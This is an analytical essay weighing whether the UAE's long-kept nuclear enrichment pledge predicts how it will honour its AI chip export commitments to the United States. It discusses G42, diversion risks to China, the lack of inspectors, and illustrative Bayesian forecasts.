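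According to Middle East Eye's account of the report, it was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, describes G42's involvement as unconfirmed but urges the Trump administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

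The Senate Democrats describe what G42 supplied as "U.S. technology", while Middle East Eye describes it only as G42's. The difference matters because American export law usually applies to goods and software with an American connection. If G42 wrote the software without controlled American components, sending it to Huawei could have been legal even if it harmed the United States.

The alleged transfer also took place before G42's promise of December 2023 and long before the current chip agreements, so it could not have broken them. It is still relevant to whether G42 was trustworthy when it made them. The newspaper's unnamed sources described intelligence that outsiders cannot examine, so the transfer remains an allegation. But the allegation is specific, and American officials took it seriously enough to debate its consequences for cooperation with the UAE.

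Another allegation raises doubts about whether the UAE's concessions last. In 2021 the Biden administration pressed the UAE to halt work on a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi, which American officials suspected had a military purpose. Intelligence documents leaked in 2023 suggested construction was continuing. Washington apparently struggled to establish that the work had stopped for good, even though a port is visible by satellite and therefore easier to monitor than a cloud company's customer list.

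### Evidence since the chips arrived

The Senate Democrats and FDD both oppose the chip sales on security grounds, but neither cites a confirmed case of AI chips leaving the UAE for China. This is less reassuring because both wrote early. The last event in the Democrats' list dates from February 2026, three months before Al Otaiba announced that the first batch of chips under the 2025 partnership had arrived, and FDD's brief is older.

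A more recent critic is Elizabeth Dent, a Gulf specialist at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy. Dent (2026) wrote *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* in November, during a scandal at Nvidia that included the alleged rerouting of its most advanced chips to China. She named the Gulf as the next place where the United States is especially exposed. She argued that Chinese users could gain access through a contractor or a cloud customer, with or without the Emirati partner's knowledge, and that only independent verification of G42's operations and ownership could settle the matter. She did not report that anyone had exploited this weakness.

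That month the Commerce Department issued interim rules that extend export controls to some forms of remote access. The rules are meant to stop a Chinese company from renting computing power that it is not allowed to buy as hardware. A data centre in the UAE will have to establish who owns and controls its customers. G42 had already promised to do this, and the rules give part of that promise firmer legal backing. Before November, a Chinese company could perhaps have rented some chips in the Gulf without anyone breaking American law, even if G42 had broken its promise.

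Washington meanwhile kept expanding its cooperation with the UAE. In November the UAE, Israel and Qatar joined a new American-backed AI arrangement, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). American officials may have seen private evidence that reassured them, but they also want Gulf money and partners in their competition with China. Their willingness to sign is therefore a poor substitute for an audit result, which neither government has published.

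Investment in the United States should be easier to observe than the use of chips, but the UAE's promise to match its own data centres with American ones is so loose that progress is hard to measure. The Senate Democrats discuss G42's stake in the chip designer Cerebras and the 15 percent of TikTok's American business that MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, acquired in January 2026, but neither would count towards the promise because neither is an investment in a data centre.

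A better candidate is Aligned Data Centers, which MGX and partners including BlackRock agreed in October 2025 to buy for about $40 billion. Aligned had about 5 gigawatts of operating or planned capacity in the United States and Latin America. If MGX could claim all of it, this purchase would nearly match the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi. If it could claim only a tenth, for instance because its partners had put up the rest of the money, that would be 500 megawatts, still more than the 200 megawatts planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE. But much of this capacity would probably have existed without the purchase. The two governments have not published the counting rule that determines whether the UAE is on schedule.

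The chips have not been in place long enough to reveal much. The first batch was announced only about seven months before the beginning of December 2026. The alleged transfer to Huawei took three years to become public, and Khan's customers bought from him for much longer before the 2003 seizure.

Seven months without reported misuse of the chips is only weak evidence that there was none, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone is misusing the chips, and that any misuse has a 10 percent chance of coming to light in that time. If none does, the official should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. If independent auditors had an 80 percent chance of catching the misuse, a clean audit would lower the estimate to about 5 percent.

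The first scheduled test comes on 6 April 2027, when G42's licence-free access to advanced chips is due to end. By then the Commerce Department will have had almost a year to check how G42 used the first batch. The public would learn little from a renewal alone, but the department could publish what its inspectors found.

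## Does the nuclear record predict how the UAE will treat its AI promises?

The UAE has held chips from the 2025 partnership for only about seven months, which is too short a time to judge how well it guards them. The nuclear pledge has been in force for almost 17 years, so people who want to sell the UAE more chips have good reason to point to it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The UAE made a costly promise about a sensitive technology and kept it.
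2. The same state, with the same incentives, stands behind the AI promises.
3. So the UAE will probably keep the AI promises too.

If this argument is bad, the UAE might still keep its AI promises, but the nuclear record would not be the reason to expect it to.

### Who makes the argument

The UAE Embassy in Washington argues most openly that the nuclear record is a reason to trust the country on AI. Its web page on AI cooperation has a section called "Track Record of Trust", which lists the 2009 nuclear agreement alongside a US customs post in Abu Dhabi and the UAE's investment in GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes classified military chips. The embassy also calls the AI partnership a "gold standard", the nuclear agreement's nickname. But it leaves out the enrichment ban, the part of the agreement that best supports its case.

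Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba, who signed the nuclear agreement, now promotes the chip deals. In his May 2025 statement, he called the new safeguards "nothing new" and cited the nuclear programme's "strict safeguards" as background. An Emirati official made the same case privately to the CSIS researchers in late 2024, complaining that American export rules grouped the UAE with "our crazy neighbors" despite its successful work with the United States on nuclear energy and space.

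These people all represent the UAE. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, is also hopeful, but it cites G42's removal of Chinese hardware, which is more direct evidence about AI than the UAE's nuclear record.

CSIS reported the official's argument without adopting it, and advised Washington to "proceed with caution" because the UAE has an interest in hedging between the United States and China. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that the UAE made no new security commitments in return for its July 2026 export-control upgrade and that the upgrade left American officials with less oversight. The article overstates the change in describing "near-unfettered access" for G42, whose approval expires in April 2027, but its criticism of the missing commitments is fair on the public evidence.

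### What each promise costs

The nuclear pledge cost little money. Buying enriched uranium abroad cost the UAE at most a few tens of millions of dollars a year more than making it would have, and buying may have been cheaper. Leber and Menton note that countries with much larger nuclear programmes have also concluded that buying is cheaper. The UAE also gave up an option to build a bomb quickly, but that option was worth less to its leaders before the 2026 war than it is now.

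The AI promises cost more than the nuclear pledge, and G42 bears those costs continually. One of its executives told the CSIS researchers that "our costs are too high at the moment due to compliance" and that G42 was losing customers to less strict competitors. The executive wanted Washington to impose the same rules on companies around the world, and so had a reason to exaggerate. But the complaint is plausible, because G42 loses revenue whenever it turns away a customer. It faces that choice constantly, while the UAE rarely has to reconsider its decision not to build an enrichment plant.

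This difference partly helps the UAE's case, because we learn more about a government when it keeps an expensive promise than when it keeps a cheap one. G42 says it scrapped Chinese hardware worth at least $1.7 billion. Even if that hardware had already lost three-quarters of its value, the loss was about $425 million. Forgoing a domestic enrichment plant would have cost the UAE $27 million a year at the highest price considered earlier, so matching that loss would have taken about 16 years. But G42 expected American chips in return, so scrapping the hardware was partly an investment.

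### Refraining and policing

The UAE can keep the enrichment ban by deciding not to build an enrichment plant. A plant would take years and specialised equipment to build, and the government would almost certainly know about it.

The UAE can keep its AI promises only if it controls what other people do. In a May 2026 speech, Al Otaiba said American technology in Abu Dhabi could serve roughly half the world's population. That would be good for business, but the UAE would have to screen customers from dozens of countries, some of whom would lie.

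Even a sincere and competent government would sometimes fail to keep Chinese buyers from using the chips. Suppose that 20 front companies for such buyers apply for access over several years, and that G42 has a 95 percent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets in is still 64 percent. A single bad customer would therefore not prove that the UAE had broken its word. Better evidence would be how quickly G42 found the customer, whether it cut off access and whether it told Washington.

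A small failure could still do harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that exporting tens of thousands of chips to the Gulf over two or three years would be a manageable risk if the main aim was to keep the most advanced AI development in the United States. But it added that this many chips would be enough to model nuclear weapons or do sophisticated intelligence analysis. G42's first large approval, for up to 35,000 chips, falls in that range.

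David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify" would deal with diversion, according to The National (2025). His point about size is a good answer to worries about theft, since a server rack is hard to hide, but it does not address customers who use the chips remotely from another country.

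The nuclear record is therefore little evidence of whether the UAE is good at policing. Its record of policing goods that pass through Dubai is more relevant, and that record is much weaker.

### Inspectors, texts and treaties

The two sets of obligations also differ in how outsiders can check and enforce them.

| | Nuclear pledge | AI promises |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Do not enrich or reprocess in the UAE | Keep chips, and access to them, from unapproved users |
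| Who has to behave | Mainly the state | The state, G42, other approved companies and their customers |
| Legal form | Binding agreement that Congress reviewed | Political statements, company undertakings and US export conditions |
| Public text | Complete | Mostly summaries; the conditions on G42 are secret |
| Independent inspector | IAEA | None; US officials and Microsoft have some access |
| Duration | Until at least December 2039 | Mostly unstated; G42's licence-free access ends in April 2027 unless renewed |
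| How Washington can change the terms | By agreement with the UAE, or by ending cooperation after a serious breach | Often by issuing a new American rule |
| Equal treatment with neighbours | Equal-terms clause | No published clause |

The biggest difference is probably that the AI commitments have no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. Those inspectors had access to the UAE throughout the life of the nuclear pledge, and wider access from December 2010, when the Additional Protocol took effect. The nuclear record is therefore evidence of how the UAE behaves when outsiders are likely to catch it cheating. Expecting the same behaviour with AI chips means assuming either that the monitoring is about as good or that the UAE would have kept the nuclear pledge without inspectors, and there is no good evidence for either assumption.

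Recent declarations do not fill the gap. The Pax Silica declaration that the UAE signed in January 2026 is non-binding, according to Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative*. In November the UAE signed another declaration, with the United States, Britain, Japan, India and five other governments, to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Signing it makes a later breach more embarrassing for the UAE but does not give inspectors a right to enter.

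A closer counterpart to IAEA safeguards may be possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that nuclear material and advanced chips both have civil and military uses, can be counted, and come from a small number of suppliers. But it treats the limits of the comparison as equally important. One limit is that counting chips reveals less than counting uranium. A bomb needs a certain amount of uranium, so a count gives an inspector much of the information they want, whereas a customer can misuse a chip that never leaves the building.

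Some researchers want to deal with this by building the checks into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes mechanisms that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip was used within agreed rules. It identifies chips exported to less trusted countries as likely to be one of the first applications, partly because many honest buyers there would welcome a way to prove they comply. G42 would be an obvious candidate, since it already complains that Washington distrusts it despite its precautions.

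G42's proposed Common Operating Picture has a similar purpose, but G42 would run it voluntarily. The New Lines Institute suggests making chip trackers part of the rules between the two countries. That would bring the AI promises closer to the nuclear pledge, because G42 could no longer stop the tracking without breaking an obligation.

Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule removed limits on Chinese remote access, because Washington had imposed them through export licences that G42 no longer needs. The Commerce Department's November rules on remote access have since restored some protection. But the American terms have now changed twice in five months, while the ban in the nuclear agreement has not changed since 2009.

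### What the UAE needs from the United States

The UAE depends on the United States more for AI chips than for nuclear fuel, because it has several fuel suppliers outside the United States but no comparable alternative for advanced chips. According to public reports cited in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, China made about 200,000 of Huawei's main AI chip in 2024 and was expected to make about 400,000 of that chip and its successor in 2025. The UAE alone hoped to import 500,000 American chips a year, which were more powerful than Huawei's, and China did not have enough chips for its own companies.

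The UAE will also keep needing new chips, because the ones it has will fall behind within a few years, and its plans increase that need. Almheiri writes that the UAE's president wants AI agents to run half of all federal government operations within two years. A government that relies this much on American technology has a strong reason not to provoke a cut-off. This is the best argument for expecting the UAE to keep its AI promises, and it does not depend on the nuclear record.

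But a cut-off would work slowly, because chips that have already arrived would keep running, whereas a reactor eventually stops without new fuel. The more chips the UAE has, the less it would lose from a pause in deliveries. The earlier Just Security article points out that the Gulf states could also freeze their investments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize chips that belong to American companies. Seizure seems very unlikely while the UAE wants new chips, but the enrichment ban carried no comparable risk, because there was never any enrichment equipment in the UAE to seize.

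The threat also works only if Washington is willing to carry it out. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States must build more computing capacity with partners abroad to outscale China. G42 would know that an administration that agreed would be reluctant to halt a 5-gigawatt project over a few bad customers.

Emirati officials told CSIS they were willing to separate from China in AI mainly because they thought the United States was ahead. If that changed, the UAE could turn back to Chinese companies, as it did for 5G mobile networks. Microsoft executives thought American cloud services would soon be too difficult to leave, but G42 is trying to avoid this by designing its services to run on many types of chip. So far, though, it has worked mainly with American suppliers, which the United States can also control.

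### The pull of China

No large trading partner wanted the UAE to enrich uranium. A domestic enrichment plant would have alarmed the country's suppliers and neighbours, and the UAE could buy enriched uranium abroad. Its leaders and the people around them had little to gain commercially from breaking the ban.

The UAE has AI chips that Chinese companies want and cannot easily buy. China is also the UAE's largest trading partner. According to CSIS, the UAE government put non-oil trade between the two countries at $82 billion in 2023, 34 percent more than in 2021. Their air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang in July 2024, and Huawei was a top sponsor of Dubai's main technology fair that October.

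Emirati officials have described their China policy in different ways. One told CSIS that the UAE was putting "all our eggs in one basket" with the United States. Another said policymakers regarded a complete break with China as "anathema". Both statements can be true if the UAE separates from China in AI but trades with it in everything else. When the 2025 partnership began, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, that the UAE could deepen its technology ties with the United States while preserving its trade with China.

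Such a split is reasonable, and the United States trades with China too. But companies that do business with both sides have to maintain it internally. A Chinese firm that already ships goods through Dubai has local partners, bank accounts and perhaps an Emirati subsidiary, all of which would help it pose as an ordinary customer.

CSIS also found it odd that China did not publicly object when G42 removed Chinese equipment, since China has retaliated against other countries for similar steps. Its researchers wondered whether the Chinese and UAE governments had reached a quiet understanding, but had no direct evidence of one. China may simply have wanted to protect its other business in the Gulf.

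### A small leadership with a reputation to protect

Defenders of the UAE can reply that its leaders have unusual power to make companies comply. CSET lists centralised government among the reasons the Gulf states became early American partners in AI. When the US government objected to Huawei equipment in G42's data centres, a few people could order its removal, and they seem to have done so.

Centralised power helps the UAE keep its promises most where its leaders control the company, and less with the many private traders and cloud customers they do not know. It also makes a promise easier to reverse. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, so the official who might be expected to investigate a leak at the company has an interest in the outcome. The nuclear programme, by contrast, had a separate regulator and foreign inspectors.

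Reputation gives the UAE another reason to keep its word. It has publicised its nuclear "gold standard" for years and now uses the phrase for AI. G42 told Semafor about its "gold-standard" security after Washington reportedly left the company out of the first chip approvals in October 2025. A scandal over diverted chips would damage both the nuclear and AI campaigns.

A good record also helps companies under American rules. Under the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS considers a company's "compliance capabilities and track record" when deciding whether to approve the company for the exception covering military and other sensitive goods. An Emirati company that wants this approval therefore has a reason to avoid misconduct. But misconduct harms a company's reputation only if someone discovers it, so this incentive works best alongside good monitoring and cannot replace it.

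### How much the record should change a forecast

A simple calculation shows why a long record can be weak evidence. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates of the UAE's behaviour.

Suppose a state is either reliable or opportunistic. A reliable state tries to keep its promises even when breaking them would benefit it, while an opportunistic one keeps them only while doing so suits its interests. Suppose also that, before looking at the nuclear record, an American official thinks the UAE is equally likely to be either.

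Keeping the nuclear pledge was cheap, so both kinds of state would probably have done it. Say that a reliable state would have kept it with a probability of 0.98, and an opportunistic one with a probability of 0.90. Bayes' rule then gives the official's new belief that the UAE is reliable:

(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.49 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.52

The official's belief has risen from 50 percent to about 52 percent. If the pledge had been hard to keep, an opportunistic state would have been much more likely to break it, so the same record would have raised the official's belief further.

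Suppose also that a reliable state has an 85 percent chance of keeping its AI promises, since honest screening can fail, and that an opportunistic one has a 50 percent chance. Before considering the nuclear record, the official would put the chance that the UAE keeps its AI promises at 67.5 percent.

| Cost of keeping the nuclear pledge | Chance a reliable state keeps it | Chance an opportunistic state keeps it | Belief that the UAE is reliable | Forecast that it keeps its AI promises |
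|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.98 | 0.90 | 52 percent | 68 percent |
| Moderate | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61 percent | 71 percent |
| High | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75 percent | 76 percent |

If the UAE gave up little by making its nuclear pledge, the nuclear record raises the estimated chance that it will keep its AI promises by less than one percentage point. Even if the pledge had required a large sacrifice, the increase would be only about nine points, because the UAE could act in good faith and still screen poorly.

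The UAE has kept the pledge for many years, but each year after the first adds very little evidence that it is reliable. An opportunistic state that found the ban easy to keep in 2012 would have found it easy in 2013 for the same reason. If the official treated each of 16 years as a fresh test and applied the first set of probabilities to each, the belief in reliability would rise to about 80 percent, which would be too high.

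Keeping the ban in a year when the incentives changed is stronger evidence of reliability. The 2026 war gave the UAE more reason to want a nuclear option. If a reliable state had a 95 percent chance of keeping the ban through those months and an opportunistic one had an 80 percent chance, the official's belief that the UAE is reliable would rise from 52 to 56 percent. Approval of a Saudi enrichment plant would be an even harder test.

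Evidence about AI companies can easily outweigh the nuclear record. G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, a firm overseen by the same man who chairs G42. Suppose an opportunistic state would be twice as likely as a reliable one to allow such a transfer. The official's belief that the UAE is reliable would then fall from 52 percent to about 35 percent. If the removal of Huawei equipment were one and a half times as likely from a reliable state, the belief would rise back to 45 percent. Other numbers would also be reasonable, but each of these events probably deserves more weight than the years the UAE has gone without building a plant it did not need.

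The calculation also assumes that a state is equally reliable in every field. The UAE's nuclear officials might keep their commitments scrupulously while a technology company such as G42 does not. In that case, we could infer little about G42 from the nuclear promise, even if keeping it required sacrifice.

### Promises that depend on how rivals are treated

The equal-terms clause suggests another possibility, that the UAE is willing to keep strict promises as long as its neighbours do not get a better deal. The UAE asked to stay within limits it had chosen itself, and also obtained a written promise about how the United States would treat others.

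The nuclear record does not yet show whether the UAE is this kind of state or a fully reliable one. At the beginning of December 2026, no neighbour had an American nuclear agreement in force with better terms on enrichment, apart from the older agreements that the UAE knew about when it signed. The 2015 Iran deal came closest to a test, and the UAE complained but kept the ban.

UAE officials have also linked their cooperation on AI to American behaviour. One told CSIS that "as a partner we need stability", and said the UAE government hesitated to separate further from China because Washington had not explained what would earn the country a better export status. The official was speaking before the July 2026 upgrade and was also bargaining, but the remarks are direct evidence that the UAE adjusts its efforts to what it expects in return.

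American policy on the UAE's access to chips has been unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted that access, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. G42 was excluded in October, then received licence-free access the following July. Just Security doubts that the latest arrangement will last, because Saudi Arabia and Israel will want the same treatment and new American leadership could reverse the arrangement.

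The UAE is now ahead of Saudi Arabia on chips but will be behind it on enrichment if the Saudi nuclear agreement takes effect. Leber and Menton see both sets of concessions as part of an American effort to keep the Gulf monarchies' support during the war. Because Saudi Arabia held out for better nuclear terms than the UAE's, and the UAE has its equal-terms clause, a concession to one can become a grievance for the other.

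Forecasting Emirati behaviour therefore requires forecasting American behaviour too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the UAE would have an 85 percent chance of keeping its AI promises if Washington treated it as well as the UAE's rivals, and a 60 percent chance if it did not. If the chance of equal treatment is 70 percent, the overall chance that the UAE keeps its promises is 77.5 percent. If the chance of equal treatment falls to 40 percent, the overall chance falls to 70 percent. That 7.5-point drop is about ten times as large as the rise that the undemanding nuclear pledge produced in the earlier example.

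A grievance over chips might also be harder to notice. The equal-terms clause gives the UAE a formal way to raise a neighbour's better nuclear terms, but the clause has no published equivalent for chips. If Washington treated Humain better than G42, the UAE could respond without renouncing anything. G42 could screen its customers less carefully, and American officials might not find out for years.
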